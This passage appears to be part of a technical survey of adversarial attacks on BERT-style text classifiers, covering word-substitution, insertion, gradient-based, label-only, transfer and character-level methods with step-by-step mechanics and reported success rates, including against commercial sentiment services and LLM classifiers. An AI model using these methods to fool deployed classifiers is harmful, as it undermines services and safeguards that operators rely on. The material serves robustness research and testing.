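In an invented example, three pieces with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a perplexity of 4.6. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 give 10.7, so one piece that doesn't fit can push a combination down the ranking even if the others fit very well. The attack joins the pieces of each of the 10 remaining combinations into a word and tries these words on the classifier.

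The other 990 combinations need no queries, since the attacker's own copy of BERT does the ranking. The ranking takes computation, though, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With K = 48, a word of three subwords has 110,592. However, few words need this step. On IMDB it raised the average time per review only from 14.2 to 16.0 seconds, compared with 42.4 seconds for TextFooler.

Li and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that skips every word the tokeniser splits. On Yelp, this raised BERT's after-attack accuracy from 5.1% to 7.1% and the share of words changed from 4.1% to 4.3%. When they attacked the longer sentence of each MNLI pair, after-attack accuracy rose from 11.9% to 14.7% and the share of words changed from 7.9% to 9.3%. Rare words are thus useful targets, but most of the attack's success does not depend on them.

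### BAE: masking, replacing and inserting

BAE hides the target word, such as "good" in "the food was good", and takes BERT's 50 most probable words for the gap as candidates. It makes a new prediction for each word it attacks, using the text with any earlier edits, so the candidates fit the altered sentence.

Because the model can't see the hidden word, BAE relies more on filters. It rejects stop words, replacements that are a different part of speech and, in sentiment tasks, antonyms. Garg and Ramakrishnan also required a similarity score of at least 0.8 in their own tests, a looser limit than in TextAttack's version. If several fillers change the label, BAE chooses the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, as TextFooler does.

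BAE can also insert words, which neither TextFooler nor BERT-Attack does. For "good", it would place a mask on either side of the word, as in "the food was ___ good", and fill it in the same way. This gives four variants:

- BAE-R replaces the word.
- BAE-I inserts a word to its left or right.
- BAE-R/I does one or the other.
- BAE-R+I replaces the word and then inserts another next to it.

The table shows BERT's accuracy before and after these attacks in the 2020 tests. MR has 1,067 film reviews of about 20 words each. The classifier sorts TREC's 500 questions into six types and labels each of Subj's 1,000 sentences as subjective or objective.

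| Attack | MR | TREC | Subj |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| TextFooler | 30.7% | 42.8% | 69.5% |
| BAE-R | 44.1% | 37.2% | 77.2% |
| BAE-I | 32.1% | 32.2% | 74.6% |
| BAE-R/I | 20.3% | 23.6% | 64.0% |
| BAE-R+I | 19.2% | 20.2% | 58.5% |

Garg and Ramakrishnan also report results on Amazon, Yelp and IMDB reviews, but those tests used only 100 texts each, averaging 10 to 18 words. The Yelp and IMDB figures therefore aren't comparable with those for TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which come from 1,000 much longer reviews.

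Most of BAE's advantage over TextFooler comes from insertion. With replacement alone, BAE was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of the paper's seven datasets. For 24.3% of the MR test reviews, BAE-R/I succeeded but replacement alone failed, while for 12.9%, BAE-R/I succeeded but insertion alone failed. Insertion also keeps every original word, which partly explains its high similarity scores, though an added word can change the meaning as much as a replaced one. On MR, the average similarity was 0.96 for BAE-I and 0.87 for BAE-R.

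The TextFooler result shows that figures from different papers may not be comparable. Jin and colleagues had reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 11.5%, rather than 30.7%, with the same attack. The test sets were almost the same size, so the difference probably comes mostly from the settings, including the minimum similarity score.

### CLARE: three edits at every position

BAE inserts words only next to those it has ranked highly, and it chooses these positions before generating candidate words. CLARE removes both restrictions. At each position, it considers three edits, which *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a news item about "the government's cybersecurity chief".

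| Edit | Masked text | Some of the fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | the government's ___ chief | security, surveillance, cryptography |
| Insert | the government's cybersecurity ___ chief | technology, defense, intelligence |
| Merge | the government's ___ | chief, consultant, administrator |

Merging replaces two neighbouring words with one mask, so it shortens the text by a word. If the filler is one of the two original words, as with "chief" here, the edit simply deletes the other. CLARE merges only within noun phrases, because this gives more grammatical results. Together, the three operations could in principle turn any text into any other.

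CLARE uses RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and sets minimum values instead of taking a fixed number of predictions. For a filler z in the masked text x̃, the candidates are the words for which

p(z | x̃) > k and Sim(x, x̃ with z) > ℓ.

*A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), which describes a later attack that reuses these values, gives k as 0.005 and ℓ as 0.7. Raising either limit makes the text more fluent or more similar to the original, but fewer attacks succeed.

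For each edit, CLARE picks the filler that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It keeps the best of the three edits at each position and applies these, starting with those that reduce confidence most, until the predicted label changes. Like PWWS, it tests actual replacements before deciding the order. It allows only one edit per position, so it can't merge "New York" into "Seattle" and then replace "Seattle" with "Boston".

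Li, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks combining insertion, replacement and merging succeeded 79.1% of the time on AG News. Insertion alone reached 68.1%, replacement alone 66.7% and merging alone 47.2%. BERT-Attack, which only replaces words, reached 63.4% in the same tests.

### What the original tests found

The first two attacks are easiest to compare because Li and colleagues tested BERT-Attack on the same 1,000 texts per collection that Jin and colleagues used for TextFooler. In every row of the table, the target is BERT fine-tuned on the collection being tested. The results date from 2019 and 2020.

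| Collection | Words per text | Accuracy before | Attack | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 157 | 95.6% | TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| | | | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| | | | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
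| | | | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | TextFooler | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| | | | BERT-Attack | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |

These figures come from Li and colleagues. For TextFooler on Yelp, Jin and colleagues report the same accuracy after the attack, but slightly different values for accuracy before the attack (97.0%), words changed (13.9%) and queries (827).

The two attacks succeed almost equally often, but BERT-Attack changes far fewer words. It replaced about six in an average Yelp review, compared with 20 for TextFooler. It also used far fewer queries to test replacements, about 116 per Yelp review compared with 586 for TextFooler, not counting queries used for ranking.

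Some of BERT-Attack's advantage may come from its looser similarity limit rather than its candidate replacements. Li, Zhang and colleagues applied the same kind of similarity check to BERT-Attack and TextFooler, using 1,000 texts of at most 100 words from each collection. BERT-Attack still succeeded more often on AG News (63.4% against 56.1%), but TextFooler succeeded more often on Yelp (77.0% against 71.8%). BERT-Attack changed fewer words on both, a more consistent advantage than its success rate.

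BERT-Attack was less effective on very short texts. On SNLI's second sentences, which average eight words, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 7.4%, while TextFooler reduced it to 4.0%. Li and colleagues expected context to be less helpful in such short sentences and suggested combining their method with synonym replacement for them. That explanation is plausible, but BERT-Attack also changed fewer words (12.4%, compared with 18.5% for TextFooler), so the test doesn't isolate the effect of context.

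### Does it matter that the attacker and the target are both BERT?

BERT-Attack takes its replacement candidates from BERT, but it reduced the accuracy of a recurrent network on Yelp from 96.0% to 1.1%, a larger drop than against BERT itself. This result doesn't support the idea, suggested by the phrase "BERT against BERT", that the attack works because both models derive from the same pretrained model.

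Garg and Ramakrishnan's BAE-R attack was less effective than TextFooler on most datasets when the target was BERT, but more effective in 13 of 14 tests against a recurrent and a convolutional network. They suggest that the replacement words BERT predicts may not disturb the internal representations of a classifier that started from the same weights.

But the result may have another explanation. Garg and Ramakrishnan built the two older networks on counter-fitted word vectors, the kind TextFooler uses to find synonyms. TextFooler's replacements would then have vectors close to those of the original words, which should make these networks hard to fool. Jin and colleagues had used GloVe vectors instead, and TextFooler reduced their recurrent network's accuracy on MR to 3.1%, compared with 25.5% in Garg and Ramakrishnan's test. BERT's accuracy under attack differed much less in proportion between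 the two tests, at 11.5% and 30.7%.

CLARE provides a more direct test. When Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced RoBERTa with BERT as the source of candidates, the success rate against a BERT classifier hardly changed, from 79.3% to 78.4%, but the attack had to change 8.3% of the words instead of 6.3%. Using BERT both to generate candidates and as the target seems to be a slight handicap at most.

### What the masked language model contributes

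In another test, Li, Zhang and colleagues removed CLARE's requirement that a BERT-like model give each replacement word a probability above 0.005. Instead, they drew 200 random words for each position and kept those that passed the similarity check. The success rate on AG News rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, so words that suit the sentence are not especially good at fooling the classifier. Part of the increase may come from having more candidates, since at most 199 words can each have a probability above 0.005, and usually far fewer do.

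The random words also made the texts much worse. New grammatical errors rose from an average of 0.17 to 0.71 per text, and the similarity score fell from 0.76 to 0.61. Perplexity under GPT-2 rose from 86 to 163, compared with 63 for the original texts. The masked language model keeps the sentence readable while still leaving enough candidates for the attack to work.

An attack can also check fluency after choosing synonyms. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried this with a version of TextFooler that used GPT-2 to reject candidates that read badly. On Yelp, its texts had the same perplexity as BERT-Attack's, about 90, even though it changed more words. But it still introduced 1.21 grammatical errors per text, compared with 0.27 for BERT-Attack. Its success rate was 34.0%, down from 77.0% for ordinary TextFooler, so most of TextFooler's successes evidently depended on synonyms that did not suit the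 sentence.

A masked language model can also suggest replacements for more words. In the earlier example, TextFooler could not replace "cybersecurity" because the word is missing from its word vectors, but CLARE found replacements from the context.

### Words that fit but mean something else

Masked language models can propose antonyms as replacements, such as "bad" for "good", a problem that counter-fitting corrects in word vectors. Leaving the original word visible to the model, as BERT-Attack does, should reduce the problem. In Hauser and colleagues' 2021 survey, people rated BERT-Attack's swaps as closer in meaning than BAE's, but they rated both poorly, and the attacks also differ in other ways. Li and colleagues acknowledge that BERT-Attack's candidates can still be antonyms or unrelated words.

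Antonym filters catch only some bad candidates. BERT-Attack and BAE apply them in sentiment tasks, but an antonym can also change the right answer when the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Many bad candidates aren't antonyms, so a filter would let "dog" replace "cat".

The similarity score mostly reflects how many words have changed. Across Jin and colleagues' classification tests, the share of words changed accounted for 94% of the variation in average similarity scores. They took this as a sign that both numbers are useful measures of how far a text has changed. It also suggests that the score adds little information about which words the attack used. Replacing one "good" with "bad" in a long review may lower the score less than swapping in several harmless synonyms. Of the four attacks in Hauser and colleagues' survey, BAE had the strictest similarity limit,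 but its swaps still got the lowest ratings for meaning.

Synonym lists fail in the opposite way, because many words have several senses. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example of "the restaurant service was poor", where a context-free method may replace "poor" with "broke", although "terrible" would keep the meaning. *AdvExpander* (2020), which introduced an attack that adds text instead of swapping words, found that TextFooler had changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer". Jin and colleagues list similar errors of their own, such as replacing "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money. The part-of-speech filter can't catch this error because both words are verbs.

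Few words pass both tests, so attacks succeed much less often when candidates must pass both. The GPT-2 filter reduced TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 56.1% to 23.1%. Hauser and colleagues instead required BERT-Attack's replacements to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original word in the counter-fitted vectors. BERT-Attack's success rate on AG News fell from 79.4% to 20.7%, and BAE's, already low under its strict limit, fell from 14.3% to 0.3%.

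## What does an attacker gain from seeing inside the model?

A score-based attacker learns about the classifier one query at a time, whereas a white-box attacker can use the gradient, which points in the direction that increases the loss. Attacks on image classifiers shift each pixel slightly in that direction, and the result is still an image.

Text can't be shifted slightly, because the classifier has one fixed vector for each subword in its vocabulary and almost all the points in between belong to no subword. Suppose that vectors have only two dimensions, that a token has the vector (1, 0), and that the gradient there is (0.4, −0.2). One step along the gradient leads to (1.4, −0.2), where there is probably no token. The nearest real token may be the original one, or it may lie in a direction where the loss doesn't rise. Liu, Yu and colleagues, who developed CWBA, argue that earlier attacks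 that optimise freely and then jump to the nearest word get biased results, and that those that steer towards existing word vectors are unstable because the vectors are so sparse.

### HotFlip: rating every swap with one gradient

HotFlip considers only real tokens and uses the gradient to rate them. If token b replaces token a, the loss changes by roughly

ΔL ≈ (v_b − v_a) · ∇L,

where v_a and v_b are the two vectors and ∇L is the gradient at v_a. The formula treats the loss as an even slope around the original token. In the example above, a candidate at (2, −1) differs from the original by (1, −1), so it scores 0.4 × 1 + (−0.2) × (−1) = 0.6. A candidate at (0, −1) differs by (−1, −1) and scores −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2, which means that the swap would probably make the classifier more confident in the correct label.

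Seeing inside the model makes the search for effective swaps much faster. A news item of 43 tokens and a vocabulary of about 30,000 subwords allow some 1.3 million single swaps. A score-based attack would need a query to test each one, whereas HotFlip estimates the effects of all of them from one backward pass and some multiplication.

But the largest estimates are the least reliable. A third candidate at (3, −2) lies in the same direction from (1, 0) as the first but twice as far away, so it scores 1.2 and ranks top. The slope at (1, 0) may be a poor guide to the loss at that distance. An attack can limit the effect of these errors by running the classifier on the leading candidates and computing a new gradient after each swap, as HotFlip does.

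HotFlip's character edits also require a model with a vector for each character. BERT has none, as both Liu, Yu and colleagues and Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out, so an attacker can't compute a character gradient and can use the formula to rate only subword swaps.

### GBDA: optimising a distribution over texts

GBDA, the 2021 attack by Guo and colleagues, optimises a table of numbers instead of editing a text directly. The table has a row for each position in the text and a column for each subword in the vocabulary, and softmax turns each row into probabilities. At the start, nearly all the probability is on the original tokens. The attack then adjusts the table until texts drawn from it tend to fool the classifier.

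The difficulty is that drawing a token is a discrete choice, and a gradient can't pass through it. The Gumbel-softmax method gets round this. One way to draw a token is to add random noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and pick the token with the highest total. If the noise is g = −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1, this procedure picks every token with exactly its own probability. Gumbel-softmax keeps the noise but replaces the final pick with a softmax:

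w_j = exp((ln p_j + g_j) / T) / Σ_k exp((ln p_k + g_k) / T).

The temperature T controls how close the result comes to a single choice. The table shows one draw among three tokens, with invented numbers.

| Token | Probability | Noise | Log-probability plus noise | Weight at T = 1 | Weight at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.31 | 0.341 | 0.002 |
| fine | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.998 |
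| dull | 0.1 | −0.3 | −2.60 | 0.034 | 0.000 |

An ordinary draw with this noise would pick "fine". At T = 1, the classifier instead receives a blend of the three vectors, Σ_j w_j v_j, in which "fine" has a weight of 62.5%. Because the blend changes smoothly with the probabilities, the attack can compute how to adjust them. CWBA uses the same method with T = 1 on selected parts of words, although Liu, Yu and colleagues describe the noise as uniform rather than Gumbel.

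GBDA minimises a sum of three terms:

margin loss + λ_lm × (−log-likelihood of the text) + λ_sim × (1 − similarity).

The margin loss suits this purpose better than cross-entropy, the usual training loss. When the classifier is 99.9% confident in the correct label, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to that label's logit is only 0.001 in size, which leaves the attack very little gradient to follow. The margin loss keeps a slope of 1 until it reaches zero, after which the attack can work on the other two terms. Requiring the wrong label to lead by κ also helps because a blend that barely fools the classifier may stop fooling it once real tokens replace the blend. CWBA sets κ to 7, which with two classes corresponds to 99.9% confidence in the wrong label.

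The second term favours fluent text. It scores the blended text with a language model that predicts each token from those before it, and this model must share the target's vocabulary. The third term compares meaning with BERTScore, which uses vectors that take context into account to match each token of the original with the most similar token of the new text. Both terms are differentiable, so they can guide the search from the start, whereas TextFooler's filters only reject texts that have already been produced.

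However, they are penalties rather than limits, and their weights affect the results. In the CWBA paper, GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News to 3.5% but made 76 character edits per text. In a 2024 re-test by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, it made 18 edits and succeeded on only 42% of texts. Different settings probably explain much of the gap. The first result doesn't show how well GBDA works with small edits.

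After the optimisation, GBDA draws actual texts from the table and runs the classifier on them until one succeeds. This check is also necessary because the tokeniser may split the joined text into different subwords from those the attack chose.

### TextGrad: choosing places and words separately

TextGrad, which Hou and colleagues published in 2023, follows gradients in a similar way but separates two decisions that GBDA makes together. One set of variables, z, determines where to edit, and another, u, determines what to put there. The vector at position i is

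(1 − z_i) v_i + z_i Σ_j u_ij v_ij,

where v_i is the original token's vector and the v_ij are the vectors of its candidates. With z_i = 0 the original stays, and with z_i = 1 a candidate replaces it. During the search both sets of variables can take values between 0 and 1. The attack follows the gradient and, after every step, moves the variables back into the permitted range. It then treats them as probabilities and draws real texts from them.

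This design lets the attacker directly cap the number of edits, because the z values may not add up to more than a chosen limit. It also searches a short list of candidates for each position instead of the whole vocabulary. Speed was one of the aims, so that developers could run the attack repeatedly while training a classifier. In the 2024 re-test on BERT, TextGrad was faster than GBDA on four of five collections, taking 8.0 seconds per AG News text compared with 13.9. The exception was SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, where TextGrad took 19.9 seconds and GBDA 9.3.

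### Does the gradient lead to better edits?

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared attacks with and without gradients, using two versions of Charmer, their character attack. The ordinary version runs the classifier on every candidate sentence and keeps the one with the highest loss. The gradient version gives each candidate a weight, feeds the classifier a weighted blend of all their vectors, uses the gradient to improve the weights, and then picks the candidate with the largest weight. These two versions are much more alike than GBDA and TextFooler, which differ in too many other ways to show what an attacker gains from gradients.

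The table shows their results on BERT. QNLI and RTE, like MNLI, are collections of text pairs.

| Collection | Success: gradient | Success: queries | Edits: gradient | Edits: queries | Seconds: gradient | Seconds: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 86.9% | 98.5% | 7.3 | 3.7 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| MNLI | 99.1% | 100% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| QNLI | 81.2% | 97.7% | 3.5 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 9.2 |
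| RTE | 72.6% | 97.0% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| SST-2 | 97.5% | 100% | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The gradient version was faster on all five datasets, though only slightly on AG News and SST-2. But it succeeded less often on all five and needed about twice as many edits on four. The best blend of sentences has a loss at least as high as that of the best real sentence, because a blend can put all its weight on that sentence. But a blend of several sentences may have an even higher loss, and the sentence with the most weight in it may not work as an attack on its own.

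This result comes from one implementation, by researchers whose main method is the query-based version, and blending whole sentences is cruder than GBDA's blending of tokens. Still, it fits Yoo and colleagues' 2020 finding that ranking words by gradient did no better than deleting them one by one. Gradients seem to save time rather than reveal edits that a slower score-based attack would miss.

An attacker who has the model's parameters can also run any score-based attack on their own copy, as often as they like, without anyone noticing. This may be more useful for fooling a classifier than the gradient.

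### When only the label comes back

Label-only attackers have two common ways to work without confidence scores.

HQA-Attack first replaces many words with random synonyms until the classifier's label changes. It then restores the original words one at a time, keeping each restoration if the label stays wrong. For the words that must remain changed, it looks for synonyms closer to the original meaning. After the random start, every query gives useful information because the text is close to the point where the label changes. For example, if the random start replaces 12 words and the attack can restore nine, the resulting adversarial example has three changes.

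LimeAttack instead estimates importance scores from labels alone. It borrows from LIME, which explains a model's prediction for a text by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour on variations of that text. LimeAttack submits versions of the text with random words missing and records which versions change the label. Suppose it submits ten versions of a positive review, five with the word "superb" and five without. If the label turns negative for one of the five with "superb" and four of the five without it, the word gets a score of roughly 4/5 − 1/5 = 0.6. After ranking the words by score, LimeAttack chooses replacements by beam search.

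*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, August 2026) combines three label-only attacks. It runs HQA-Attack first. If that produces no acceptable text, it returns to the original text and runs VIWHard, which uses its own classifier to guess which words are important, without querying the target. TextHacker runs last and updates its importance scores as it searches. The three attacks share a budget of 1,000 queries per text. They may change at most 10% of the words and must keep the similarity score at 0.9 or higher.

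Chen and colleagues chose this sequence by searching the possible chains of three attacks from a pool of seven. They ran a genetic algorithm on 100 film reviews, with BERT as the target, to balance success rate against the share of words changed. There are only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 chains, although they say that testing them all would be impractical. A population of 30 over ten generations can require more than 210 evaluations, unless many chains repeat.

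The table gives success rates for OASIS and for four of the attacks on their own. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT. Qwen2.5 is a large language model from 2024. Chen and colleagues used it both with instructions alone ("zero-shot") and after fine-tuning.

| Attack | DistilBERT, AG News | DistilBERT, Yelp | Qwen2.5 zero-shot, AG News | Qwen2.5 fine-tuned, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 36.8% | 75.1% | 60.4% | 41.2% |
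| HQA-Attack | 32.5% | 73.9% | 19.3% | 40.4% |
| LimeAttack | 12.9% | 19.0% | 53.6% | 15.7% |
| VIWHard | 12.2% | 12.5% | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| TextHacker | 9.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% | 15.7% |

On three of the four targets, HQA-Attack accounts for almost all of the chain's success, and the other attacks add between one and four percentage points. Against the zero-shot model, HQA-Attack is weak but LimeAttack is strong, so a ranking of label-only attacks on one classifier may not hold for another. A fallback attack is therefore useful, regardless of how good the search that selected it was.

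One comparison in the OASIS paper is hard to explain. HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 55.8% of Yahoo questions against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, but another chain that also begins with HQA-Attack succeeded on 49.5%. Adding fallbacks should not reduce the number of successes if the first attack has the same budget in both cases. Either the budgets differed or the results vary a good deal between runs, and that much variation would make OASIS's small leads unreliable.

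### When the target gives no answer until the end

A transfer attack does all its searching on substitute models. In 2020, Li and colleagues tested how well this works for BERT-Attack by submitting texts it had made against one model to another. The models included BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT, and a recurrent network, which was an LSTM for IMDB and ESIM for MNLI.

| Texts made against | Tested on | IMDB: accuracy left | MNLI: accuracy left |
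|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | BERT | 83% | 60% |
| Recurrent network | BERT-large | 87% | 59% |
| BERT | Recurrent network | 78% | 59% |
| BERT | BERT-large | 86% | 43% |
| BERT-large | Recurrent network | 75% | 60% |
| BERT-large | BERT | 71% | 45% |

BERT-large classified 98.2% of the original IMDB reviews correctly. Attacking it directly reduced this to 12.4%, but texts made to fool the ordinary BERT reduced it only to 86%. On MNLI, texts made to fool the ordinary BERT roughly halved BERT-large's accuracy, from 86.4% to 43%.

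Some of that apparent transfer on MNLI may come from edits that changed the correct answer, since every competent model should then change its label. Human judges agreed with the original MNLI label 90% of the time before the attack and 70% after it. On IMDB, agreement fell less, from 91% to 85%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues still found this contrast between tasks in 2024. The highest transfer rate for either Charmer or TextFooler was 55.5% on MNLI, from BERT to the similar model RoBERTa, and 9.8% on AG News. Neither attack transferred clearly better than the other, although Charmer edits characters and TextFooler edits words.

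*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) reports much higher rates, also on AG News. It attacks several substitutes at once in the hope that a text that fools them all will fool a model none of them resembles exactly. When the target is BERT, the substitutes are ALBERT, RoBERTa, a recurrent network and a convolutional one. For each text, the attack goes through these steps:

1. It chooses four different sets of weights for the substitutes. Each set defines a combined confidence score, the weighted sum of the substitutes' margins for the correct label.
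2. For each set, it ranks the words by deletion and swaps in synonyms that lower the combined score, going past the permitted amount of change (0.2 instead of 0.15).
3. It puts original words back, choosing those that matter least to the attack, until the text is within the limit.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times per set, which gives up to 40 altered texts.
5. It replaces some of the changed words in each text with close synonyms and checks whether the substitutes are still fooled. A text that works only in its exact wording is less likely to transfer.
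6. It submits the ten most robust texts to the target, and the attack succeeds if any of them changes the label.

Overshooting and then restoring words lets the attack correct poor choices caused by errors in the ranking. The table compares the attack's success rates on BERT with those of six other attacks. BBA is a score-based attack designed to save queries, and LeapAttack is a label-only attack that estimates where the classifier's decision changes. "Ensemble" runs TextFooler on combined substitutes, and HAWR learns general rules for replacing words.

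| Attack | Access | Queries allowed | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Scores | 100 | 47.1% | 18.8% | 14.8% | 7.1% |
| BBA | Scores | 100 | 61.7% | 40.5% | 44.0% | 45.4% |
| LeapAttack | Labels | 100 | 63.1% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 26.1% |
| HQA-Attack | Labels | 100 | 61.4% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Ensemble | Transfer | 10 | 19.1% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 37.4% |
| HAWR | Transfer | 10 | 38.0% | 22.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
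| SEP-Attack | Transfer | 10 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 93.0% | 99.1% |

Allowing ten submissions per text greatly raises an attacker's chance of success. If each altered text had a 9% chance of fooling the target, close to the best AG News rate from 2024, and the chances were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 1 − 0.91¹⁰ = 61% of the time. The real gain is smaller because variants of one news item are not independent, but a success rate over ten tries is still not comparable with the older single-try rates.

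The more elaborate parts of the method contribute little on AG News. The success rate was 57.3% with random weights for the substitutes and 58.4% without the selection in step 5. That step tests only one synonym for a news item of average length, so a large benefit would be surprising. Most of the advantage over Ensemble must come from the search or from the number of different texts the method submits.

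The near-perfect rate on IMDB also depends on how much of a review the attack may change. If the limit of 0.15 is a share of words, as it seems to be, the attack can replace 32 words in an average IMDB review. BERT-Attack needed to replace about nine when it could see the classifier's scores. Liu, Xu and colleagues report neither similarity scores nor human judgements, so some of the successes may be reviews whose meaning has changed.

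They also tried the attack on two commercial sentiment services with 100 Yelp reviews, and it succeeded on 64.1% against Alibaba Cloud and 75.3% against Google Cloud. The best attack with 100 queries reached 59.8% against Alibaba Cloud and 37.1% against Google Cloud. Against three language models used as classifiers (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5), it succeeded on 32% to 42% of AG News texts and 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates don't show how well the attack works on newer ones.

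### Queries, gradient steps and seconds

Query counts can understate how much computation a white-box attack needs. Liu, Yu and colleagues report 6.1 queries per AG News text for the white-box CWBA and 319 for the black-box DeepWordBug. But CWBA runs 300 optimiser steps each time it tries to fool the classifier. It tries with two words, then three, and so on up to 15, for a maximum of 14 attempts. The reported figure apparently counts attempts rather than optimiser steps. A version that chose words at random, and usually failed, used 13.4 queries, just under the maximum, which supports this reading.

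On that reading, an average attack takes about 6.1 × 300 = 1,830 steps. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, whereas a DeepWordBug query requires only a forward pass. The table lists the query counts alongside the times that Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured on BERT with a single A100 GPU.

| Attack | Access | Queries, AG News (2022 paper) | Seconds, AG News (2024) | Seconds, SST-2 (2024) |
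|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWBA | Gradients | 6.1 | 174.2 | 33.8 |
| GBDA | Gradients | 5.8 | 13.9 | 9.3 |
| TextGrad | Gradients | – | 8.0 | 19.9 |
| Charmer | Scores | – | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| BERT-Attack | Scores | 213 | 5.6 | 239.8 |
| TextFooler | Scores | 357 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| BAE | Scores | 419 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| DeepWordBug | Scores | 319 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

CWBA uses one fiftieth of DeepWordBug's queries on AG News but takes about 215 times as long. It succeeded more often in the 2024 test (87% against 61%). For a text of 200 characters, Charmer needs about 2,060 queries per edit, or about 7,600 for an average attack, but it finishes in under nine seconds because the classifier can process many candidates at once. An optimiser such as CWBA must finish each step before starting the next.

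Average running time can also be misleading. BERT-Attack averages 240 seconds on SST-2 with a standard deviation of 1,763 seconds, so a few sentences must have taken hours while most took far less. The delays probably come from ranking subword combinations for rare words, which takes time but no queries.

A tight query limit can also reverse the advantage of having scores. With 100 queries, TextFooler did worse than both label-only attacks on all four collections in the SEP-Attack comparison. On most IMDB reviews, ranking the words would use up all 100 queries before TextFooler changed anything. BBA, which uses scores more sparingly, beat the better label-only attack by 7.5 percentage points on AG News and 17.6 on IMDB, but was slightly behind on the short MR reviews.

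Transfer attacks do almost all their work without querying the target. SEP-Attack submits at most ten texts, but it takes 21 seconds to prepare them for an AG News item and 245 seconds for a Yelp review. Before that, the attacker has to train four classifiers for the same task, which requires labelled examples like those used to train the target. This can be worthwhile for someone attacking a commercial service, who has reason to limit queries. A developer testing their own model has no such reason, so computing time is a fairer measure for that purpose than the number of queries.

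## How do character-level attacks choose their typos?

A character attack has far more edits to choose from than a word attack. TextFooler considers at most 50 replacements for a word, while a text of 100 characters has nearly 12,000 variants that differ from it by one character. Early attacks choose an important word but do little to select the typo they put in it. Later ones compare individual typos, which takes many more runs of the classifier unless the attack first narrows down the positions to edit.

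### The edits and their edit distances

Most character attacks use a few simple edits. The table applies them to "foolish" and adds a synonym for comparison.

| Edit | Result | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a letter | fooglish | 1 |
| Insert a space | foo lish | 1 |
| Delete a letter | folish | 1 |
| Replace a letter | foolesh | 1 |
| Replace a letter with a look-alike | fo0lish | 1 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | fooilsh | 2 |
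| Replace the whole word | silly | 6 |

A swap counts as two edits because edit distance allows only insertions, deletions and replacements. A single insertion or deletion would change the word's length, and a single replacement would change only one of the two letters. Turning "li" into "il" therefore takes two replacements, or a deletion and an insertion. A variant called Damerau–Levenshtein distance counts a swap as one edit, which better reflects how typing errors happen.

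Edit distance also ignores what characters look like. Replacing an "o" in "foolish" with a zero counts as one edit, and so does replacing it with a "k", though the zero is much easier to overlook.

### DeepWordBug: choose the word, then misspell it at random

DeepWordBug is a score-based attack that ranks words and misspells the most important ones. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, tried four ways of ranking. One replaces each word with the "unknown" token, as PWWS later did. Two others measure how much the word adds when the classifier sees only the part of the text before it or after it. If F is the classifier's score for its prediction, then

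head score = F(x_1 … x_i) − F(x_1 … x_{i−1}),

tail score = F(x_i … x_n) − F(x_{i+1} … x_n).

The fourth, the combined score, is the head score plus λ times the tail score. For example, the word "favorite" could be scored in the line "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", using invented numbers. If "This is definitely my" scores 0.60 and adding "favorite" raises the score to 0.90, the head score is 0.30. If "restaurant" alone scores 0.55 and "favorite restaurant" scores 0.80, the tail score is 0.25. With λ = 1, the combined score is 0.55.

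A recurrent network processes text from left to right, so one pass gives every word's head score. BERT processes the whole text at once, so each partial text requires a separate query. The combined score therefore takes about two queries per word.

These scores may also be less informative for models that do not read in order. In the 2018 tests on eight collections, the attack reduced the accuracy of a word-level recurrent network by an average of 68% with tail scores and 63% with the unknown token. On a character-level convolutional network, the unknown token worked best, reducing accuracy by 49%. Head scores reduced it by only 11%, the same as choosing characters at random. Gao and colleagues did not test a transformer.

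After ranking the words, DeepWordBug swaps two neighbouring letters, replaces a letter with a random one, deletes a letter or inserts a random one. It doesn't compare different typos in the same word. As published, it keeps misspelling words until it has used up a fixed edit distance, without checking whether the label has changed.

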